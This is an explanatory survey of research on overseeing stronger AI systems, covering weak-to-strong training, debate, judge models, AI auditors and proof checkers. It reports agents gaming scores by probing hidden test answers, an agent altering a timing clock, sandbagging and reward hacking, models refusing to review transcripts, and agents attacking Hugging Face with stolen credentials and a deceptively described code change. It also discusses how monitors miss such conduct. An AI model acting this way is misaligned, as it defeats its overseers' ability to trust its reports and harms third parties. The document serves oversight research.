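The most striking results since 2023 come from having AI do the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used two small open models, Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat as the supervisor. The main task was again predicting which chatbot reply people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best of them recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings and code, and recovered 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

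The contest was unequal. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and invented new methods, while the people tuned existing ones. The agents could also submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they were partly choosing methods that suited the test. Some agents cheated, including one that noticed the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor. Others worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

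The transfer results are therefore more informative than the 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where the human result was about half that. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. The researchers tried only one method, one of the best, on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. Accuracy rose by half a point, which could have been chance, but they suspect that they asked the model for its judgements too crudely.

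One of the agents' methods, which scored 0.93, shows that such training may need little from the supervisor. Without using any labels, it first searches the student's internal states for a pattern that separates better replies from worse ones. It then uses the supervisor's labels to decide which end of the pattern means "better". Finally, it gives little weight to labels that conflict with the pattern and trains the student to give the same verdict whichever reply comes first.

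Like the previous method, the confidence reward of Burns and colleagues recovers more of the gap by favoring the student's answer over the supervisor's when they disagree. That makes sense if the student has already learned the right answer, but if it is confidently wrong, both methods discount the labels that might have corrected it. A developer who wants the supervisor to act as an independent check should be wary of methods that score well by giving its labels less weight.

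### A weak critic that does not judge

Another approach is to give the weak model an easier job. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), Jin, Li and colleagues had a weak model comment on a strong model's answer without supplying the right answer or judging whether the strong model's was correct. The comment might point out a missing condition or suggest checking a boundary case. The strong model then revised its answer.

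On 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters solved 71.7% on the first attempt. After comments from a 1.7-billion-parameter model that could solve only 40% on its own, it solved 75.0%, or two more problems. Microsoft's Phi-4 gained more from the comments of a smaller model from the same family on a test of following precise instructions, where its score rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On difficult science questions, its score rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%.

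The gains on the science questions look larger when the strong model gets 16 attempts at each question and needs only one to be right. By that measure, comments raised Phi-4's score from 83.8% to 90.4%. But an overseer would still have to pick out the right attempt, which is the job the critic was supposed to avoid.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the comments. Jin and colleagues did not test the strong model revising its work with no comment, or with a comment of its own. They did reuse the worst comments, preferring ones that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On the science questions, this eliminated the gain over 16 attempts. On the instructions test, Phi-4 still solved 88.0% within 16 attempts with the worst comments, compared with 77.8% with no comments, so much of the benefit there may have come from a second try.

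Jin and colleagues also trained strong models on the comments, so that the models would improve without a critic later. Phi-4's average score on the instructions test rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions, a smaller Qwen model rose from 38.2% to 42.7% at its best point in training but fell to 39.3% by the end. Before training, the researchers discarded every comment that did not lead to a correct revised answer. This requires already knowing the right answers, so this version doesn't yet work for tasks that nobody can check.

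Still, the experiment distinguishes restricting an overseer's subject matter from restricting its task. The researchers restricted the critic's task but let it comment on any subject. This helped because a critic can give useful advice without knowing the answer. "Check the boundary case" is good advice in many problems, and a strong model can ignore it when it doesn't apply. But if the strong model decides what to do with the advice, the critic cannot block a suspect answer, so something else needs the authority to reject it.

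Other researchers have given weak models similarly limited roles. In *Woodpecker Distillation* (2026), a weak model alters individual steps in a strong model's reasoning. If changing one step leads the strong model to the right answer, that step was probably where it went wrong. *CritICL* (2026) describes a method that collects weaker models' failures, turns them into written criticisms and shows the relevant ones to a stronger model while it works. This can help only if the stronger model is prone to similar mistakes, whereas Yeomans regards shared failures as disqualifying in a supervisor.

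### How success falls as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes as the overseen system gets further ahead of its overseer. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and a system trying to defeat it. In Mafia, a party game, the overseers must identify a hidden culprit through discussion. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looks for a flaw that another model has hidden in a program. In Wargames, the overseer tries to contain an AI in a simulated crisis.

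The researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If an overseer has rating G and its opponent has rating H, then:

probability that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Each model had two ratings in each game, one as an overseer and one as an opponent, plus a general rating based on people's votes between chatbots' answers. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in a game would win 1 time in 11, or about 9%. The researchers then fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability.

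They used these lines to estimate the success of *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted to oversee an even stronger one. Small steps are easier, but every step must succeed. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is only 33%. The table gives the estimates for a gap of 400 points in general ability, using the best number of steps for each game.

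| Game | Which side gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

The estimates fall further as the gap grows. Debate has by far the highest estimate, at 51.7%, but that is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, random play almost never succeeds.

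These figures are not reliable estimates of the chance of controlling a real system. The researchers did not run the chains of overseers, the opponents were ordinary models told to misbehave, and the linear trends may not continue beyond the models tested. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better mainly because their altered programs worked more often, and the flaws in them were no harder to spot. The study does show that a given gap in general ability can matter much more in one kind of oversight than in another.

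Engels and colleagues suggest that the Debate results are promising for an agent specialised in oversight, because judges improved with general ability while debaters did not become more persuasive. But all their overseers were general models, so the experiment didn't test specialisation.

### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

In theory, oversight need not fail as the gap between supervisor and system widens. In an *interactive proof*, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that has unlimited computing power and may be lying. The verifier can't find the answer itself, but it can ask questions that a lying prover is very unlikely to answer consistently. Debate adds a second powerful prover that is rewarded for exposing the first one's lies.

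*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI models through debate. Two models take turns arguing for their answers, a person judges which one gave the most true and useful information, and each model is trained to win. The judge does not have to search for flaws in an argument, because the opposing model has an incentive to point them out.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her to split the total, and she answers 15 up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100. Bob says the second figure is wrong. Alice must split that range too, and Bob again picks the half that contains the lie. After about seven rounds they reach a single number, say 91, which Alice has to claim is prime. The judge only has to check that her figures add up and that 91 is 7 × 13. A range of a billion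 numbers would take about 30 rounds.

Irving and colleagues prove that debate with a polynomial-time judge can settle every problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. It includes every problem in NP and, most computer scientists believe, much harder ones. A judge that only checks one model's evidence can handle only problems in NP.

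The judge may also have to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the result of every operation, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, then Alice's result for that operation and its two inputs. If there are s operations, the judge reads log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million operations.

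### What the proofs assume

These theorems assume that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge makes no mistake on the final step. They also assume that the debaters are opponents. If Bob helps Alice deceive the judge, nobody points out the lie. For human judges and ordinary questions, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They have not proved this claim and regard it as something to test.

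One weakness appears only when computing power is limited. Suppose Alice falsely claims that a very large number is prime. A fast test can show Bob that it isn't, but the test doesn't reveal any factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number, which is infeasible at that size. If he picks the wrong range, Alice wins. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and it arose in earlier experiments without anyone designing it.

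Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, offer a partial solution. Bob gives each statement a probability of being true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a statement where his estimate is off and say in which direction. If neither of them can tell where the flaw is, Bob can spread his doubt over all the statements, and Alice can't gain an advantage. They prove that Bob can do this with effort comparable to Alice's, provided each argument splits into only a few statements at a time.

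Bob can also defeat some correct arguments. An honest Alice is sure to do well only if she can answer every subquestion herself and her argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only small doubts about its conclusion. A claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two thirds of them do, since a few flawed studies would not change the majority. An argument that fails if any one of a hundred delicate steps is wrong is much less stable. The protocol rejects unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. Later co-authors who could follow the proof found and fixed it.

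### Debate with real models and people

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) was one of the first broad tests of debate, though its models are now old. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued, and models of equal or lesser ability judged. On nine sets of questions, the researchers compared debate with letting the judge answer alone and with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

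Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every kind of task. Debate compared less favorably with judges answering alone. It helped most of the judges when the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see, though giving the judge the article worked better. Without such an article, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did better without debate. A judge can evidently be too weak to benefit from an argument that exposes the truth. The theorems rule this out by assuming that the judge gets the last step right.

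Consultancy matters because it resembles how most people use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is like a judge with a single consultant. When Kenton and colleagues let the consultant choose which answer to defend, judges were as easily convinced by wrong choices as by right ones. With an opponent present, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice but somewhat more likely to reject a right one.

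Human judges have habits that the theorems leave out. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied people who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. In the first of two experiments, 192 participants answered hard two-choice questions with help from a version of GPT-4 that was right on 75% of them. Some first read the model's arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not overall.

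As with the basketball scores, such an overseer has to do better than accepting every answer, which here would be right 75% of the time. A person who switches to the other answer on half of the model's errors, but also on one in six of its correct answers, is still right only 75% of the time.

In the second experiment, participants read long answers from the model and then checked them online, with or without research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. If an overseer's checks only increase trust, they are worse than no checks, since other people may rely on an answer because it was checked.

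Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a more hopeful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both people and models working alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right, perhaps partly because they talked longer about harder questions. Much of the success of people working with the model could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model. The people contributed knowledge that the model lacked, and that advantage shrinks as models become more knowledgeable.

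### What this means for narrowness

Broad, weak models improved stronger ones both as labellers and as critics, so an overseer doesn't have to be narrower than the system it checks to be useful. The evidence is weaker against the claim that only a narrow overseer can reliably catch a stronger system's errors, because the broad overseers here often missed errors or did little better than chance. But they were also weak, and none of the researchers compared them with equally weak but narrower ones, so their failures can't be attributed to breadth.

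Debate offers the best support for the claim that narrowness *helps*, but it narrows the size of the question rather than the range of subjects a judge must understand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe two models debating a large change to a program. The dispute shrinks until the judge only has to find out which version of a software library is in use, which is far easier than reviewing the whole change. But nobody knows in advance which question the judge will have to settle. In the next debate it might be a point of tax law or the dose of a drug, and a judge who understood only software could not settle it.

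Debate is also relevant to whether a narrow overseer is enough. The judge in the prime-counting game only needs to add and to test one number, but would never find the false count alone. Bob finds it, and to do so he must be able to follow any argument Alice makes. If the overseer includes everything needed to reach a sound verdict, it includes Bob, who has to be about as broad as the system he opposes.

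## Specialised learned checkers compared with general models

Developers often hope that they can train a smaller model only for checking, instead of building an overseer as broad as the system it checks. The smaller model may have less knowledge than that system, but training in judging might still make its verdicts better than those of a general model that is only prompted for one.

### How developers train a checker

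Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe three usual steps for training a judge model. First, developers collect questions, answers from various models, and verdicts on those answers from people or a strong model. Then they choose a form for the verdict, such as a score for one answer or a choice between two. Finally, they fine-tune an existing language model on these examples to return similar verdicts.

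In *JudgePanel*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to grade chatbot replies. They started with 20,000 pairs of replies, each with a human label for the better one. A panel of strong models judged each pair, discussed it if they disagreed, and passed it to a final judge if they still couldn't settle it. In one example, five shirts take four hours to dry in the sun, and the user asks how long twenty would take. Both replies gave 16 hours. One panel member pointed out that shirts dry side by side, so the answer is still four, and the panel declared a tie. The researchers kept about 8,500 discussions that reached the human verdict and trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write such discussions on its own. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts and for discussions that improved its verdicts.

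A process reward model, or step grader, grades each step in a chain of reasoning. The version in *ScalePRM* (2025) takes a problem and a proposed solution, labels each step "correct" or "incorrect", and gives a final yes or no. An outcome grader takes the same text but judges only the final answer.

A *content classifier* decides whether a text belongs to some unwanted category. OpenAI's "cyber classifiers", for example, screen for hacking. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behaviour, discusses them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report covers an incident in July 2026 in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had switched the classifiers off for the hacking test that the agents were taking, and METR thinks the classifiers would probably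 have blocked many of the agents' actions. But they also hindered METR's own investigation until OpenAI provided access without them, because people who study an attack have to handle much of the same material as people who carry one out.

The three kinds of checker differ in how narrow they are. The step graders that researchers have tested most check only mathematics. A content classifier makes one kind of judgment about text on any subject. The JudgePanel model also handles any subject, but it was trained only to compare replies.

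### A small model that beat GPT-4

The strongest evidence for specialists comes from a model that describes the *neurons* inside another model. Neurons are small units in a language model that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to describe what makes a given neuron respond.

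The researchers began with several candidate descriptions of each neuron. Another model used each description to predict how the neuron would respond to various texts, and the researchers compared these predictions with the real responses. They then trained the explainer on the descriptions that led to the most accurate predictions. By automatic measures, its descriptions were about as good as a human expert's. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-author of the work and co-founder of Transluce, the organisation behind it, says the explainer also outperformed GPT-4, which is probably about ten times larger. He takes this as direct evidence that developers can build strong overseers without waiting for stronger general models.

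This is good evidence for this task, but the task suits a specialist unusually well. The neuron's real responses provide the correct answers without human labelling, so researchers can make as many training examples as their budget allows. General models have also had little reason to learn how neurons behave. A specialised grader of essays or legal advice would have neither advantage.

The automatic score is also imperfect, because a description can score highly by suiting the model that makes the predictions without being clearer to people. Steinhardt thinks this probably happened to some extent, although the higher-scoring descriptions looked better when the researchers checked some by hand. The explainer also only describes neurons, so somebody else has to decide whether a neuron that responds to, say, flattery is a problem.

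### Fine-tuned judges away from home

Early specialists that graded written answers were less capable than they appeared. In 2024, Huang and colleagues examined four fine-tuned judges whose developers had reported results close to those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each did well on the test that came with it. The scores from one of them, Prometheus, had a correlation of 0.86 with the reference scores in its own test, while GPT-4 managed 0.74. On another judge's test, which asked for the better of two answers, Prometheus agreed with the reference verdict only 25% of the time. Scoring each answer separately and comparing the scores raised that to 54%, against 84% for GPT-4. (GPT-4 had supplied the reference verdicts for both tests, which probably flattered it.)

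The judges had also learned to reward style. Huang and colleagues gave them pairs of answers in which the wrong one was more fluent or more detailed than the right one. All four judges chose the right answer less than half the time on every set, and one chose it only 16.5% of the time on the hardest set. GPT-4 chose it 64% to 77% of the time.

Changing the instructions given to a judge called Auto-J barely changed its accuracy. It was right 58.3% of the time when told to look for factual errors in answers and 59.6% of the time with its ordinary instructions. Fine-tuning had in effect left it able to answer only one question. After similar training, DeBERTa, a much smaller model that only classifies text, came within about one point of another judge's accuracy on that judge's own test. Huang and colleagues concluded that the fine-tuned judges were "task-specific" classifiers.

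Those judges had 7 or 13 billion parameters and are now old, so their failures don't settle what specialised training can do. The table gives some results from a more recent comparison by Qian and colleagues on RewardBench, a widely used set of answer pairs, and JudgeBench, a harder set covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Guessing would score about 50% on either.

| Judge | Trained specially to judge? | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
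|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 84.5% | 63.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | No | 89.9% | 67.1% |
| ArmoRM-8B | Yes | 88.4% | 55.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | Yes | 90.5% | 65.8% |
| JudgePanel (14B) | Yes | 91.3% | 74.5% |

ArmoRM, a small specialist, beats Llama on RewardBench but does little better than guessing on JudgeBench. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter model by training Llama to reason, without training it specifically to judge, and that alone brought it level with the large specialist. Better general reasoning may therefore provide some of the gains that people credit to training in judging.

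But the JudgePanel model beat all the others on both tests, and on two more, despite having a fifth as many parameters as the largest. It was also less sensitive to the order of the answers. On JudgeBench, it chose correctly in both orders 68.0% of the time, against 53.0% for DeepSeek-R1-70B. Training it on a few hundred more examples from related sources raised its JudgeBench score to 77.9%. This is a success for specialised training, but the JudgePanel model started from a newer base model than the two large general models in the table, and none of the general models was among the strongest of 2026.

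Specialised checkers also do better than general models at checking answers against a known solution. This can be difficult because a checker has to recognise that "NaCl" and "sodium chloride", for example, are the same answer. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 3,989 university-level science questions. When the models had to give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, the best fine-tuned checker, xVerify-9B-C, was right 91.0% of the time, compared with 83.5% for a general Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

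The specialist caught more wrong answers than the general model but also rejected more correct ones. If "recall" in the study means the share of correct answers accepted, as it appears to, the published figures imply that the specialist rejected about 96% of wrong answers and 15% of correct ones, while the general model rejected about 75% and 6%. The specialist rejected 46% of correct answers in mathematics but under 6% in chemistry, so a test on chemistry alone would not have revealed its high error rate in mathematics.

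A checker can also go out of date. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained three models, each by three methods, to choose between a right and a wrong answer from the same older, weaker system. On mathematics problems, every judge did worse when tested on answers from newer, stronger systems. Part of that drop would affect any checker, because stronger systems' mistakes are less obvious. But retraining on the stronger systems' answers improved the judges, so their original training examples also contributed to the drop. The judges also did worse on questions that had not appeared in their training. An organisation may therefore have to collect new labelled mistakes each time it replaces the system it oversees, and until it does, its checker is weakest on the newest system.

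Step graders have the same difficulty with unfamiliar work. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B led an older test of finding the first mistake in a solution, with a score of 78.3 out of 100. On the harder problems that Pandit and colleagues assembled, it scored 37.3, while GPT-5 scored 69.7. General models such as Qwen2.5-72B also fell, from above 60 to below 20. UniversalPRM-7B, a step grader with only 7 billion parameters, judged individual steps better than Qwen2.5-72B, with a balanced accuracy of 64.2%.

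One weakness of step graders comes from how developers train them. Many learn to predict whether a step could still lead to the right final answer, rather than whether the step is correct, so they can pass a false claim that doesn't affect the answer. A proof may have no final answer, in which case the grader has learned to test for the wrong thing.

How a judge is trained also matters. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two judges of images and text on a test that neither had trained on. The judge trained only to imitate labelled examples did badly. The other, trained through reinforcement learning to reason before giving a verdict, did better, scoring 82.2% on safety and 60.6% on whether an image matched its description. General methods are also replacing task-specific graders. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a general method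 that scores both single steps and finished work. Using it to choose among nine possible actions at each step raised an agent's success on a set of command-line tasks from 49.8% to 54.3%. Using it to choose among complete solutions raised accuracy on competition mathematics by about 20 percentage points.

Specialised training can clearly make a model a better judge, but the gain is most reliable on work that resembles the training examples. An overseer should also catch unexpected problems, and for those a current general model may be the safer choice even if it scores lower on familiar tests.

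### General models as auditors

Reading through what an AI agent did is a job of this kind, because the agent may misbehave in a way that nobody has labelled before. METR (2025) published 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks to measure how well general models can detect misconduct in them. The main kinds are *reward hacking*, which means breaking the rules of a task to get a good score, and *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability.

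METR split each transcript into pieces and asked a general model to score the signs of misconduct from 0 to 10 and give a reason. It reported results only for transcripts that people had reviewed. It set the threshold so that 5% of the harmless ones raised an alarm, about as many as its staff could examine during an evaluation. At that threshold, the best monitors detected 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

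In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) reran the tests a year later with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts, and an overseer that refuses detects nothing until somebody notices and replaces it. Different instructions might have persuaded the two models, but Hall and Thompson kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

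Detection of sandbagging hardly rose in a year when models improved a great deal, possibly because the monitors lacked evidence. METR found that hiding an agent's private reasoning from the monitors clearly reduced detection of sandbagging but made little difference to detection of reward hacking, which tends to show up in the agent's code. An agent that deliberately underperforms may leave a transcript that looks exactly like honest failure. No checker that reads one transcript at a time, whether general or specialised, can detect such cases. METR suggests that doing so might require comparing an agent's performance across many tasks.

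The test may also be easier than real oversight. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and found none for most kinds of sandbagging. It produced those sandbagging examples by instructing a model to sandbag and then editing the instructions out of the model's recorded reasoning. Many of the resulting cases are obvious. But monitors missed obvious cases too. In one, an agent altered the clock that timed its program, so the program appeared to run much faster. OpenAI's o4-mini gave this a suspicion score of 0 and reported that nobody had tampered with the timing.

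In an Anthropic test of auditing whole models, a person working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three models that were openly trying to sabotage their tasks, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. This is encouraging, but models that sabotage openly are the easiest kind to catch, and five models are too few to give a useful detection rate.

### How many of the flags are right

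As with the citation checker, a smaller share of an auditor's flags are right when misconduct is rare. Suppose the auditor has a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and 1% of 10,000 transcripts contain misconduct. The auditor flags 80 of the 100 bad transcripts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. So 80 of its 575 flags are right, or about 14%, and it misses 20 bad transcripts.

If 10% of the transcripts were bad, the same auditor would raise 800 correct flags and 450 false ones, so 64% of its flags would be correct. The proportion of bad transcripts in METR's collection doesn't indicate which case is more realistic, because METR went looking for bad ones.

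Flags can be useful even when 86% of them are wrong. A reviewer who reads all 575 flagged transcripts finds 80 bad ones, compared with about six in 575 transcripts chosen at random. False alarms are a much bigger problem if the overseer acts on each flag automatically, since it would stop six harmless agents for every harmful one. To make even half the flags right at this level of misconduct, developers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.8% without losing any detection. METR says there is still much room for improvement when only very few false alarms are acceptable.

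Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors don't look suitable where people must catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. Such an estimate doesn't require knowing which flags are right:

share of bad transcripts = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, so the estimate is (5.75 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. But when misconduct is rare, a small error in the assumed false alarm rate can greatly distort the estimate. If the false alarm rate on these transcripts is really 5.5% and the calculation uses 5%, the estimate will be 1.7%, which is two thirds too high. If 20% of transcripts contained misconduct, the same error would raise the estimate only to 20.5%. A checker's false alarm rate can easily change by half a percentage point on a new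 kind of work, so estimates of rare misconduct should be checked against a human-reviewed sample.

### When the auditors make mistakes

METR used a general model to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched and summarised about 1,300 relevant transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The work used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was too much to check thoroughly.

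Some mistakes were plain errors. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and METR didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expects there are other errors it never found.

The analysis agents also tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked another analysis agent, using the same model, to review the case, and it made the error worse by suggesting that the first summary might have been too harsh because the other agents had given the attacker approval.

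METR also could not rule out that its auditors were lying. It saw no sign of this, but about 5% of the attacking agents ran on the same model as the auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that model had joined in activity that it recognised as out of bounds. METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the auditors' errors. However, the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the weeks available.

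These warnings fit Yeomans's worry about overseers that resemble the systems they oversee, but they don't show that a narrower auditor would have done better. METR had to reconstruct how hundreds of agents divided up work, what they believed about the rules of their test, and why they attacked a company unrelated to their assigned tasks. Nobody had a specialised checker for those questions or could have trained one without knowing beforehand what the agents would do. A separately developed general model might have been less sympathetic to the attackers, but METR's report doesn't include a comparison with one.

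### Broad overseers with other limits

Transluce wants to make general oversight more trustworthy by having the overseer give answers that people can test. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) sets out the plan. The overseer would be a large model trained mostly on experiments on another AI system, the *subject model*. A person could ask the overseer a question in ordinary English, such as when the subject model sandbags. The overseer would reply with a short program that defines the question precisely, an explanation of the program, and specific cases for which the program gives a positive result. The person could then run the program.

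For sandbagging, the program might work like this:

1. A language model writes 20 tasks that fit a given description, such as "moderately hard coding tasks".
2. The subject model attempts each task twice, once with a label that marks it as a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another language model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program reports whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points higher without the label.

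The overseer would learn to find descriptions that lead to a positive result, which is the hard part. Transluce would run such programs on many descriptions and record the results. The training text puts each result before its description, so a model that learns to predict what comes next learns to work backwards, from "the gap was more than 1.5" to the sort of task that produces such a gap. Transluce plans to use about 100,000 programs, many based on experiments in published papers, with about 10,000 inputs each. That would give a billion records and roughly a trillion tokens, enough to train a model with tens of billions of parameters.

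An attraction of the plan is that nobody has to label the examples. Transluce argues that its training data can never be wrong, because each example records what the program returned when it ran. That is true, but the result may still be a poor answer to the question. In the sandbagging example, a language model rates the replies, and if it fails to detect that one piece of code is subtly worse than another, the program will report no gap. Transluce plans to have people rate whether the programs capture the questions, which addresses part of the problem.

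Running the code is a better check when the overseer reports sandbagging than when it reports none. If the overseer names a kind of task on which the subject model sandbags, a person can generate fresh tasks of that kind and see whether the performance gap appears again. The tasks must be fresh because a search through thousands of descriptions will turn up some large gaps by chance. If the overseer finds no sandbagging, no comparable test can confirm that, just as no short test shows that a program has no security holes.

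Transluce has also not yet carried out most of this plan. Its document describes what success would look like at each stage but does not yet report any. Transluce intends to start with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on single tasks, and to move to larger ones only if training on many tasks improves performance on each. It hopes that models of around 100 billion parameters will do well on tasks they were not specifically trained for. If the plan works, the overseer will specialise in studying another model's behaviour, but it will still need to understand code, medicine or flattery to recognise misbehaviour that involves them.

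In 2025, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues described an AI with a different limit. Their *Scientist AI* would know as much about the world as possible but have no goals of its own. It would form theories to explain what it has observed and use them to estimate how likely a given statement is to be true. It would not take actions or try to please anyone. One proposed use is as a guardrail for an ordinary AI agent. Before the agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the guardrail blocks the action if that probability is too high.

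Such an overseer could hardly be narrow, because it needs chemistry to foresee that a mixture will explode and finance to foresee that a payment is part of a fraud. Bengio's proposal restricts the system's goals and actions, while Transluce's plan restricts the form of the system's answers and the task it is trained for. Neither depends on limiting the subjects the overseer understands.

Designing an overseer without goals is meant to address METR's fear that its auditors might be lying. It would do less to prevent errors such as overlooking data or reporting differences that didn't exist, since a system without goals can still make mistakes. If Bengio's system learned from the same texts as the agent it guards, it might be wrong about what is dangerous in the same ways as the agent. The 2025 proposal describes and argues for a design but gives no detection rate to compare with those of the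 auditors.

Harmful actions are rare, so this guardrail can also raise many false alarms. If a flag is right 14% of the time, a flagged action has a 14% probability of being misconduct. An overseer that reports accurate probabilities would give that figure directly, but people would still have to decide whether it is high enough to stop the agent.

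## Symbolic checkers and the limits of what they cover

Overseers trained on examples can fail on work unlike those examples. A *symbolic checker* avoids this problem because it applies explicit rules that people wrote. The citation lookup and the guard on the shop's refunds are both symbolic checkers. The most powerful symbolic checkers are programs that check formal proofs, and they are the best evidence that a very narrow overseer can judge the work of a very capable AI system.

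### How a kernel checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check every step. In Lean, one of the best known, a small trusted kernel does the checking, as Liu (2026) explains in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. People can use search programs or language models to find a proof without having to trust them, because the kernel should reject any invalid proof.

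Take the claim that adding a whole number to itself always gives an even number. Suppose the formal definition of "m is even" is that m = k + k for some whole number k. The kernel then checks a proof like this:

1. It replaces "n + n is even" with the definition, so the proof must supply a k for which n + n = k + k.
2. The proof offers n as the value of k. The kernel confirms that n is a whole number and substitutes it, which gives n + n = n + n.
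3. The proof cites the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel compares the two sides, finds them identical and accepts.

If the proof had used n + 1 as k instead, the two sides would have been n + n and (n + 1) + (n + 1). The rule doesn't apply to those, so the kernel would have rejected the proof. The kernel never has to find k itself. A proof of a famous conjecture has far more steps, but the kernel checks them the same way, by matching rules, substituting and comparing, which takes no mathematical insight.

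A kernel applies the same rules in every branch of mathematics, so it can check proofs about prime numbers, fluids or software. It is narrow only in what it checks, which is whether the proof is valid.

Rute (2025) lists three reasons Lean users would like to be able to give for rejecting a claimed solution to an open problem: the file doesn't compile, it changes the theorem's statement, or it assumes extra axioms, which are statements that the kernel accepts without proof. A tool called comparator checks for all three. Someone other than the prover writes the theorem's statement in a short separate file. Comparator then tests whether the submitted work proves exactly that statement from the standard axioms, and replays the proof through the kernel. Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, documents such a check on one of the first major AI results of 2026, the disproof of a conjecture by Paul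 Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to OpenAI, a general-purpose model found the disproof, not one trained specifically for mathematics, so in this case the checker was narrower than the system it checked.

### Proofs too long to read

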